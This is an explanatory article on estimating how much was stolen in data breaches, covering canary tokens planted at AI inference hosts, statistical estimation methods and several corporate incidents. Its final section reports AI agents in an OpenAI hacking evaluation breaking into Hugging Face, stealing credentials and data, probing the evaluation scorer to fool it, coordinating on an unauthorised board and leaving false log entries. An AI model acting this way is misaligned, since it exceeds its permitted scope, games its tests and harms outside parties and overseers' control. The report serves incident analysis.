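In November 2026 the security company Dragos published the largest public trial of this idea in AI, which targeted companies that run AI models for others, known as inference providers or hosts. From July to November, HD Moore and his team sent nearly two million prompts to popular AI services, and each prompt had its own link and credentials, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The credentials included keys to empty AWS accounts.

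Dragos found signs that attackers had stolen data from at least three hosts. The earliest breach dated to mid-July, and none of the three knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every bait request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, and the keys were later used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The hosts were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

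Canaries also help investigators date the copying. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that each canary was in a single prompt, and Dragos knew when it had sent that prompt and to which service. Two million prompts over five months is about one every six or seven seconds, spread across all the services. If a thief uses enough of the canaries, investigators can work out when the copying started and stopped at one host, much as they would from a version history with frequent changes.

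The date a canary is used is a poor guide to when it was copied. One link was opened from China 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and several devices opened it afterwards, according to *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Some links were first opened only after months, and one appeared in a company's internal chat in China, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. A lab whose canaries are still unused a week after an intrusion has not waited long enough to conclude that nothing was copied.

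### What a used canary proves

Moore told Cybernews that any attempt to use the bait would indicate that someone in the AI ecosystem had seen the original prompt. That seems right if "someone" includes software, but not every use would involve theft.

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked as not to be stored or collected. Large US companies also later opened links from requests. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. It said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached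 third parties.

This is MiniMax's own account, and even by that account it handled data that customers had asked it not to keep. But a security scanner opening a link is much weaker evidence of theft than a stranger logging in with a stolen key, because an ordinary link scanner would not normally go on to try a password on a server. Labs should therefore plant both canary links and canary credentials, and count their uses separately.

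Some leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, where resellers compete to run customers' requests at the lowest price, sellers could read and keep prompts by turning on ordinary logging. Some sellers then tried the planted credentials on Dragos's test servers. This was misuse of the data, but an investigator looking for an intruder at the host would have found none.

A request may also pass through more companies than its sender realises. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many hosts, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three of those hosts. It also withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (the access points for particular models), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the research did not show a breach of its own systems.

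Press reports disagree about which hosts OpenRouter dropped. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which relied partly on a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine notes that all three posted disclosures but that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the dropped hosts, so the identification is unconfirmed.

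The disclosures themselves are informative because the three companies described quite different failures, according to ENTER.CO:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, and that an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests to a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
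- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

Novita's mistake and MiniMax's automatic scanner could together have set off a canary without any theft. From outside, Dragos would have seen only that one company had opened a link meant for another. A canary shows that material reached somebody, but investigators still need the hosts' own records to find out how.

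### How often canaries stay silent

A canary works only if the thief copies it and then uses it. Let *f* be the share of files that the thief takes, *u* the share of copied canaries that the thief uses, and *n* the number of canaries. If each canary has the same independent chance, the probability that all of them stay silent is

(1 − *fu*)^*n*

Suppose a thief takes a tenth of a lab's files and uses 5% of the canaries among them. Each canary then has a 0.5% chance of going off, and the chance that all 100 canaries stay silent is 0.995^100, or about 61%. The lab would need about 600 canaries for a 95% chance of at least one alarm. The table gives the result for other thieves with 100 canaries.

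| Share of files taken | Share of copied canaries used | Chance that all stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 61% |
| 50% | 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 100% | Less than 0.01% |

A thief who tries every key is therefore very easy to catch, but one who only reads the documents may never trigger an alert. An intelligence service that wants to know how a lab trains its models, for example, doesn't need to log in to an AWS account it found in a memo.

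The placement of the canaries also matters. If the lab puts all 100 in one folder and the thief takes a tenth of the folders at random, there is a 90% chance that the thief misses that folder. The chance that no canary turns up then rises from 61% to about 90%. Spreading the canaries across folders takes little effort and avoids this.

The lab cannot work out the size of the theft from the number of alarms alone, because that number depends on *f*, the fraction of files taken, multiplied by *u*, the fraction of stolen canaries used. If 3 of 100 canaries go off, the thief may have taken 60% of the files and used 5% of the canaries among them, or taken 3% of the files and used all the canaries among them. To separate these cases, the lab needs other evidence about the thief's habits. For example, if nearly every canary from one hour went off and none from the next did, that would suggest that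 the thief uses almost everything and that the theft stopped.

### Estimating the whole from two finds

When two sets of stolen material turn up separately, the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how much has not turned up. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

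Suppose police find 60 of a lab's documents on a seized laptop, and later 50 appear online, of which 12 were also on the laptop. The laptop held 12/50, or 24%, of the documents that appeared online. If it held the same share of everything stolen, the total is 60/0.24, or 250. In general,

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two finds and *m* is the number of documents in both. The lab has seen only 98 different documents, so the estimate implies that about 150 more are missing.

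The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is so small. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 238, with a 95% range of roughly 140 to 330. That range accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that both finds are random, independent samples of one theft, which is rarely true of stolen documents.

People publish what is interesting, so the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the thief took 1,000 documents, of which 100 are embarrassing, and both finds contain only embarrassing ones. With finds of 60 and 50, the expected overlap is 30, and the formula gives a total of 100. That is the number of embarrassing documents, and it leaves out the other 900. Reporters working from the same archive would produce this error, because they tend to pick the same stories.

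The finds may also be connected. If whoever posted the 50 documents online got them from the laptop, all 50 will be in both finds and the estimate will be 60, however many the thief took. If the thief sells different documents to different buyers, the estimate will be too high. For example, if the true total is 250 but only three documents reach both buyers, the estimate is 1,000.

The method is most believable when both finds are unsorted bulk copies, such as two of the thief's own servers. Investigators should apply it separately to memos, code and credentials, since each may have gone to a different buyer. If the 98 documents that have surfaced all came from this theft, the thief took at least that many, whatever the formula gives for the rest.

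## Does finding no trace mean that nothing was taken?

Often no stolen file surfaces, investigators find no sign of copying in whatever logs and laptops they have, and the lab announces that it has "no evidence" of a theft. People disagree sharply about how reassuring that should be.

Investigators who work from traces argue that copying usually leaves some record, so if a competent team searches and finds none, there probably wasn't a theft. People who assume the worst reply that finding nothing is not evidence if the team had no way to detect a theft. *…but have the weights left the server?*, an opinion post about the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents, takes the second view. Because OpenAI did not notice for days that its AI had escaped, the post calls on the company to show that the AI did not leave a copy of itself running on someone else's computer. The writer did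 not think such a copy was very likely, but thought the demand was reasonable whatever the likelihood.

Both sides can be right because they have different searches in mind. A clean result is strong evidence that nothing was taken if the search would have caught nearly any theft, but it is hardly any evidence if the search would have missed most thefts. The strength of the evidence depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that a theft, had it happened, would have left a trace that this investigation would have found.

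### How far a clean search lowers the chance of theft

Suppose 1,000 incidents each have a 10% chance of theft, so about 100 are thefts and 900 are not. Assume for now that a search never raises a false alarm. If it catches 20% of thefts, it finds 20 and misses 80. The 80 missed thefts and the 900 incidents without theft all produce a clean result, so 80 of the 980 clean results are thefts. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of theft only from 10% to about 8%.

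If the search catches 95% of thefts, it misses only five. Five of the 905 clean results hide a theft, or about 0.6%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers. If *p* is the chance of theft before the search and *d* is the detection probability, the chance of theft after a clean search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the share of all incidents in which a theft happened and the search missed it, and the denominator is the share in which the search found no trace.

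| Chance of theft before the search | *d* = 0% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 80% | *d* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |

When the detection probability is zero, the search leaves the chance exactly where it was, as people who assume the worst would expect.

In the earlier example, where responding cost 1 unit and ignoring a real theft cost 50, the lab should respond whenever the chance of theft was above 2%. If the chance was 10% before the search, finding nothing lowers it below 2% only if the search would have caught at least 82% of thefts. After a weaker search, the lab can be slightly less worried, but it should still change the passwords.

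Real searches raise false alarms, which makes a clean result a little less reassuring. If the search also flags 10% of the harmless incidents, only 810 of the 900 produce a clean result, and the 8% rises to 9%, while the 0.6% hardly changes.

The starting chance of 10% is a judgement, and one reasonable person might choose 2% while another chooses 30%. But a lab can measure its detection probability, at least roughly, and companies almost never report it in their public statements.

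### Careful thieves and small files

A single detection probability can hide large differences between thieves. Suppose the 10% chance of theft consists of a 5% chance of theft by a careless employee, whom the search would catch 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of theft by a skilled intruder, whom it would catch 20% of the time. In 2,000 incidents, each kind of thief would commit 100 thefts, and the search would miss five by careless employees and 80 by skilled intruders. After a clean search, the chance of theft is 85 in 1,885, or about 4.5%.

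The overall chance of a theft is now less than half the original figure. But if there was a theft, the chance that a skilled intruder carried it out has risen from 50% to 94%. The lab should therefore plan for an intruder who may be able to use what they took.

The chance of detecting a theft also depends on what was stolen. A search of traffic records might detect 95% of thefts of a full checkpoint but almost no thefts of a memo.

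A second search helps only if it could find what the first one missed. If two independent searches each catch half of all thefts and both find nothing, a 10% chance of theft falls to about 2.7%. If both teams read the same incomplete log, the chance stays at about 5%, the same as after one search, however many times they read it. Untriggered canaries can count as a separate search, though a weak one if the thief would never have used them.

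### OpenAI's "no indications"

OpenAI made such a statement in October 2026, after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the company said it had "no indications" at that time of him "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights, source code, or customer data".

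The statement covers one person and three kinds of material. It doesn't mention research documents, business plans or anything people said aloud. The word "inappropriately" also excludes any code he opened for his job, and an OpenAI engineer could apparently open a great deal of it. The statement doesn't describe the search, so an outsider can't tell whether it would have caught 20% of thefts or 95%. That share could well be high for weights, which few employees can copy, and much lower for code, which engineers download all the time.

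A search of file logs cannot detect overheard speech. OpenAI found a recorder in a USB port behind a television in a meeting room, two days after somebody had installed it on or about 28 September. Meetings in that room often covered proprietary research and product plans, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had modified the device so that it exchanged no data with the television, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The room had no security camera at the time. Because the device's contents were encrypted, finding it did not reveal what it had recorded.

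More evidence came from Alfozan's devices. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. They said he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like partnership terms with another company, marked "confidential", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

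An estimate based only on the device behind the television would have been far too low. Prosecutors put the recordings at more than 160 hours, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the *Financial Times*. A device in place from 28 to 30 September could have recorded at most 72 hours. If those dates and the total are right, most of the recordings came from another device or an earlier visit to the room.

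None of this contradicts OpenAI's statement, because a recorded meeting is not model weights, source code or customer data. But if the allegations are true, anyone who took the statement to mean that he left with nothing was wrong.

The prosecutors' account changed too. In mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets, engaged in espionage or acted for a foreign government. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that at a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements could be accurate, since having such material does not prove that he stole it. Investigators may also have read more of the files by then. In either case, the first statement covered only what prosecutors knew at the time.

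The case remains unproven, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), the indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting conversations, not with theft of trade secrets or espionage. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond at the November hearing. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release and were due to argue for this on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to seek a delay.

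### How Okta missed most of a theft

Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, had the records it needed after a break-in in 2023 and still undercounted. An intruder had access to files in its customer-support system from 28 September to 17 October. David Bradbury, then Okta's chief security officer, reported in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023) that the files belonged to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total, and described the investigation as final.

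On 29 November, Okta announced in *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of all users of its support system. Axios reported in *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) that this affected nearly all of Okta's customers.

Okta investigated for 14 days without seeing any suspicious downloads in its logs, SecurityWeek reported. Its investigators were looking only at the log entries created when someone opens a file attached to a support case. The intruder had gone straight to a tab that lists all the files, which creates a different type of entry. On 13 October BeyondTrust, another security company affected by the break-in, gave the investigators a suspicious network address, and searching for it revealed the file access they had missed, according to The Record.

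During those two weeks, the investigators had almost no chance of detecting anyone who used that tab, even though logging was on. They could have repeated the same search every day and found nothing.

Okta's investigators made the other mistake when they recreated the reports that the intruder had run. According to Duo, a security company, Okta checked this work after publishing the figure of 134 and noticed that one report the intruder had downloaded was larger than the version its investigators had generated. The larger file contained the full list of users, a loss that the investigators had missed when they read the logs.

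The jump from 1% to nearly all customers overstates how much more serious the breach turned out to be. For most customers the intruder took only names and contact details, which are useful mainly for sending convincing fake emails. Some of the files from the original 134 customers were more dangerous because they included session tokens, which are temporary credentials that can let a stranger take over somebody's login.

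### Fireworks, Microsoft and Mixpanel

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, disclosed in early October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On 9 November, about five weeks after discovering the breach, it added that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A customer who read only the October notice would not have known that an incomplete model might have been taken.

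By then there had been another break-in. On 24 October an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion, a maker of workplace software that used Fireworks to run some of its AI features, heard of unauthorised access on 2 November. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), "the developers", who may have been Fireworks' or Notion's, at first believed that it had affected only artificial test data.

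Four days later Fireworks warned that the intruders might have real customer records. On 8 November the companies had a confirmed list, which included transcripts of users' conversations with Notion's AI. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, but some users may have pasted passwords into those conversations. Anyone who relied on the first message would have had no reason to change those passwords for at least four days.

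Microsoft had a harder problem because the records no longer existed. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code used to authenticate logins, to read the email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft said it no longer had logs from the likely time of the theft because it kept them for only a limited time.

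In September 2023 Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation, that a program had crashed and the automatic copy of its memory had contained the key. The following March the company acknowledged that it had never found a copy with the key in it. The explanation could still be right, since the evidence may have expired with the logs, but without that copy Microsoft has little reason to prefer it to another.

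Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers, was able to identify the stolen data. On 9 November 2025 it learned that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems. It gave OpenAI the same dataset 16 days later, so OpenAI did not have to estimate the contents from permissions or file sizes. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attacker might have: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites, and account numbers.

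On 19 December OpenAI corrected its description of the people affected, adding a limited number of ChatGPT users to the "API users" it had originally mentioned. It said it had identified and notified everyone affected at the time, so the list of people had not changed.

OpenAI also stated flatly that the attacker had taken no passwords, chats or payment details. It could say this with some confidence because Mixpanel had given it a copy of the exported dataset to read. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had "found no evidence" of any effect on systems or data outside Mixpanel's. That is a much weaker statement because it depends on how well somebody searched those other systems. Even the dataset shows only what was in one known export, and would not reveal a second export that Mixpanel had missed.

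First estimates can also be too high. In January 2022 an intruder took control of a support engineer's workstation that had access to Okta's systems, and in March the company announced the maximum number of customers the intrusion might have affected. Okta (2022) later concluded that the intruder had controlled the machine for only 25 minutes and had accessed two customers' accounts. As one would expect, further evidence lowered this upper bound, which Okta had based on everything within reach, and raised the lower bound that it based on what the logs showed in 2023.

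These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often first estimates are wrong. A company that corrects its count attracts a second round of news stories, but there is no second round if the first count was right, or if it was wrong and nobody ever corrected it.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

Saying "no evidence" mixes up how likely it is that a theft happened with how good the evidence is for that judgement. US intelligence analysts must keep the two separate under Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysis issued by the director of national intelligence. The 2015 version assigns ranges of probability to the ordinary words analysts use for likelihood.

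| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence concerns the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement, and analysts usually describe it as high, moderate or low. Under the directive, analysts must not give a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake one for the other.

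Two labs might both judge a theft very unlikely, one after examining every machine that held the weights and the other after looking at a single log and guessing. The second lab is much more likely to change its mind next week, even though both gave the same probability. If Notion's customers had heard on 2 November that real records were probably safe but that confidence was low, they might have changed their passwords anyway.

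A confidence level alone is not enough either. The CIA task force had "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, but that could mean a probability of 60% or 95%.

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to put its October statement into this form. With invented figures, it might read:

> There is almost no chance that this employee copied model weights. We have moderate confidence in that judgement. Our investigators found 19 of the 20 thefts of weights that we staged as a test, but they could not examine our partners' machines. It is very unlikely that he copied source code for use outside the company. We have low confidence in that judgement, because engineers often download the whole repository and we have not examined his personal computer. We have not assessed whether he took research documents or whether he recorded conversations, which our file logs would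 not show.

This version is longer and more alarming, and a company's lawyers would probably object to publishing a probability of theft. A lab could still give it to its board or to the government, who have to decide what to do next.

The scale is too coarse for some of those decisions. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5%, and a lab with a response threshold of 2% would respond at 5% but not at 1%. The scale also stops at 1%, although the theft of a leading model might be a large enough loss to justify a response at a much lower probability. The lab should therefore give its best numerical estimate alongside the words.

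### Staging thefts to measure detection

Someone who trusts a clean search and someone who assumes the worst are often arguing about a number that neither has measured. A lab can estimate it by staging thefts on its own systems:

1. One team copies dummy files to a safe place, choosing files of the same size and kind as the real ones and keeping the dates secret. On some dates it copies nothing.
2. A second team investigates each date as it would after a real alarm, without knowing whether there was a theft.
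3. The lab divides the number of thefts that the second team found by the number staged. It does this separately for weights, code and documents.
4. It counts how often the second team reported a theft when there was none, which gives the rate of false alarms.

The investigators should have only the records that would survive in a real case. If the suspected theft happened 90 days before anyone noticed, they should not have logs from that time that the lab deletes after 30 days. Otherwise the test measures how well the lab can investigate a recent theft.

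A few tests are not enough to justify a high detection probability. If investigators find 19 of 20 staged thefts, the best estimate is 95%, but the true probability could plausibly be as low as 75%. At 75%, a search that found nothing would lower a 10% chance of theft only to 2.7%, rather than to 0.6%. To be 95% confident that the detection probability is at least 95%, the lab would need to stage 59 thefts and find every one, because if the probability were lower, investigators would find all 59 less than 5% of the time. Finding 16 out of 16 would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the search catches at least 82% of thefts, the detection probability that brought the chance of theft below the 2% threshold.

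Somebody who assumes the worst can still object that thefts staged by a lab's own staff will be easier to detect than a real theft by an intelligence service. The objection is a good one, and hiring skilled outsiders to stage some of the thefts only partly answers it. The opinion post about Hugging Face argues that legislators should make independent forensic access a condition of operating at that scale. Independent experts with that access could both read old logs and stage thefts, so the public would not have to rely on the company's account of how good its search was.

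A lab should also test its system as it was when the thief faced it. After an alarm, the lab will probably turn on more logging and keep records for longer, as Okta did when it changed its logging practices. Staged thefts on the improved system would overstate the lab's chance of having caught that thief, though they would show how likely it is to catch a future one.

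## How accurate are reconstructions when they can be checked?

A lab can stage a theft and compare its investigators' findings with a list of what its own team copied. This check is usually impossible after a real theft because only the thief has such a list, so investigators may never learn that a reconstruction that looked thorough missed half the files.

Testing an estimate requires a second source that the first investigators didn't rely on, such as the intruder's own records, the intruder's account of the break-in, or a device that police seize. Few thefts have such a source. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually good test because the victim and the company running the intruder both kept records and published accounts.

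### Two sets of records of one break-in

The intruders were AI agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and agents running on both broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after stopping the intrusion. By then it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events using an AI model run on its own machines. It had concluded that an AI system carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model the system used and didn't name a culprit.

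A fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. They could do this because Hugging Face's staff, while stopping the intrusion, had retrieved some of the agents' logs from a machine outside the company that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The staff later matched the commands in those logs to entries in the company's own logs.

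Investigators recovered 17,600 actions, but without the true total, nobody can say how complete the record was. The count is also a poor guide to the size of the loss because most of the actions failed and "went nowhere", according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had records from the other side of the break-in, but it took a while to realise what they meant. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July its security staff got an alert about strange activity on OpenAI's systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI later reported that Hugging Face's evidence also included OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

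Each company therefore had part of the information linking the two investigations, and neither had made the connection alone. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led OpenAI staff to agents misusing an internal system, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### What each company said the agents had reached

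OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The table compares it with Hugging Face's two accounts.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A limited set of internal datasets; effect on customers still under review | Five customer datasets, and operational records tied to search queries | A 16-megabyte private archive, a 731-megabyte private file, and rows from private datasets |
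| Code | No problem found in published software | Source code of one program; entry into the systems that manage code | Four private repositories downloaded; a private repository altered |
| Credentials | Several that its services used | Secrets and tokens from a production machine | Credentials for the private network, several cloud environments, the code repositories and the staff messaging service |

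The notice of 16 July was fairly accurate, partly because it claimed so little. Hugging Face said that its published software was clean, and OpenAI's records support this. They show that an agent altered a private repository but that the change never reached a release. The notice could still have reassured customers too much because, as Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, "No unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean "no write access existed."

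The estimate grew most for credentials, from "several" to a list that covered much of the company's infrastructure. The low first estimate probably did less harm than it might have, because Hugging Face had not waited for a full list. Assuming the worst works best for losses like credentials, and by 16 July the company had replaced the ones it knew about and begun replacing others as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace theirs.

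The summary of 27 July says that agents got into the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI was also able to report that the agents downloaded four private repositories. An intruder's records can show that a copy arrived, but a victim's logs rarely do.

The accounts of customers' data are harder to reconcile. Shivam reported in late July, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, that the five datasets held the solutions to ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running. In the version of the summary that Schneier quoted on 3 August, Hugging Face says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. OpenAI listed files and rows instead of datasets. Both of its large files were CyberGym material, so they may well belong to the five datasets, but it also mentioned ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating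 models. A reader can't match the two lists item by item or tell whether either company found something that the other missed.

At least one secondhand account was too reassuring. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, a security training organisation, wrote that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken. But Hugging Face counted five datasets of customer content in its own summary, and OpenAI found that an agent had downloaded the 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Hugging Face may have meant something narrower by "user data", or its claim may have been repeated without a qualification.

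### More victims and an earlier start

Hugging Face could not have seen some of the activity. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its original statement that the models had used an account on each of four other services as part of the same incident. The models used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

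OpenAI's records also showed that on 13 May an agent used a publicly exposed login to look for a file on Hugging Face, and that on 26 May other agents used exposed logins to create a repository there. OpenAI said the repository came from unrelated work and that it had no evidence of a connection with the July break-in. Still, an investigator who took the first action in Hugging Face's timeline as the first time OpenAI's agents misused a Hugging Face account would have dated that misuse about two months too late.

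### Working out what the agents were after

Investigators often use a thief's apparent aim to decide which files to examine first. Hugging Face inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's statement of 21 July likewise described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

Three outside researchers read the agents' written reasoning and reached a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were already confident of this, so knowing how to fool the scorer mattered more to them than having a legitimate solution.

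The two aims point to different files. Someone searching for stolen solutions would start with the datasets that hold them, while someone who knew about the scorer would also check results from other people's test runs. The error probably did little harm here, because both kinds of material related to the same tests. It could have done more if Hugging Face had used the supposed aim to rule out files instead of to rank them. Investigators had recovered real evidence of what the agents did, but they were guessing at the reason.

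### How the four methods compare on this case

The Hugging Face records make it possible to see roughly what each way of estimating a loss would have produced.

An estimate that assumed the agents took everything within reach would have been very large. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of connected machines, and a stolen credential let them list about 54 destinations on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI described the internal data the agents obtained as limited. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the worst-case estimate would probably still have been far too high.

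Calculating the volume of outgoing data would not have revealed the theft. The two private files that OpenAI measured total 747 megabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about six seconds. That amount would have been less than one standard deviation of a day's traffic on the quiet machine in the earlier example, and undetectable by volume on a busy site.

Copies found elsewhere were more useful than usual. The agents had stored material in two public repositories, which the security company HiddenLayer found during the incident. The material included stolen files with their contents largely intact. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. Another HiddenLayer page gives the total as 547, so the company's counts differ even for files in two known places.

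Those files are very strong evidence of what left, because somebody outside Hugging Face was able to download them. OpenAI may be able to lock down its own copies, but anybody who found the repositories while they were public could also have copied them, and neither company's record of what the agents did would necessarily show that.

Hugging Face based its estimate of five datasets on the traces, which worked well mainly because staff had obtained the logs from the agents' base. With only its own logs, Hugging Face would have had to infer what the agents were doing from the effects on its systems.

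### Rebuilding what nobody could clear

Hugging Face also had to decide which machines it could trust. The agents had left pieces of code from their test across its systems, and investigators could not tell this code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. According to SANS, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists made-up log entries among the signs of an attack by AI. Lee argued that an investigator facing this much false evidence is better off rebuilding than trying to reconstruct an attack when parts of it may never have happened. He said readers should discount his enthusiasm for the post-mortem because he helped write it.

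He is probably right about restoring service safely, because a rebuild removes a hidden program even if nobody has found it. But a rebuild doesn't reveal what the program sent out, and it can destroy the traces that might have shown this. A lab that expects to need an estimate later should copy the disks and memory before it wipes anything. The rebuilt third also doesn't measure the damage, since it includes machines that the agents may have barely touched. The company rebuilt those because it couldn't prove they were safe.

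### What METR's review could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine its side of the incident: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

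The researchers' work does not independently confirm what the agents took, because OpenAI and the researchers had agreed that the review would not cover the extent of the break-in or the claims in OpenAI's own report. The researchers did not see that report before it came out. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but no one at METR has published a separate count of stolen files.

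The review is still useful here because the researchers tested how complete their records were. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity, because technical resets had wiped parts of many of them.

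If the true share is 90%, a sample of 100 will usually come within about 6 percentage points of it, so the transcripts might have lacked 4% to 16% of the activity. The test also covers only activity that was mentioned on the board. If an agent never mentioned an action and a reset then erased that part of its transcript, neither source would contain it. Some agents also communicated through other channels, although the researchers thought these carried a small minority of the messages.

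Few victims of theft have a figure like this. A lab could produce one after a break-in by taking a random sample of events from one record, such as its billing data, and checking how many also appear in another record.

The researchers said that getting more records led them to significantly expand and revise their report. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196, selected by a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board. For example, the researchers first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of some joint project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. This small mistake would have led an investigator to look for a plan that the word did not refer to.

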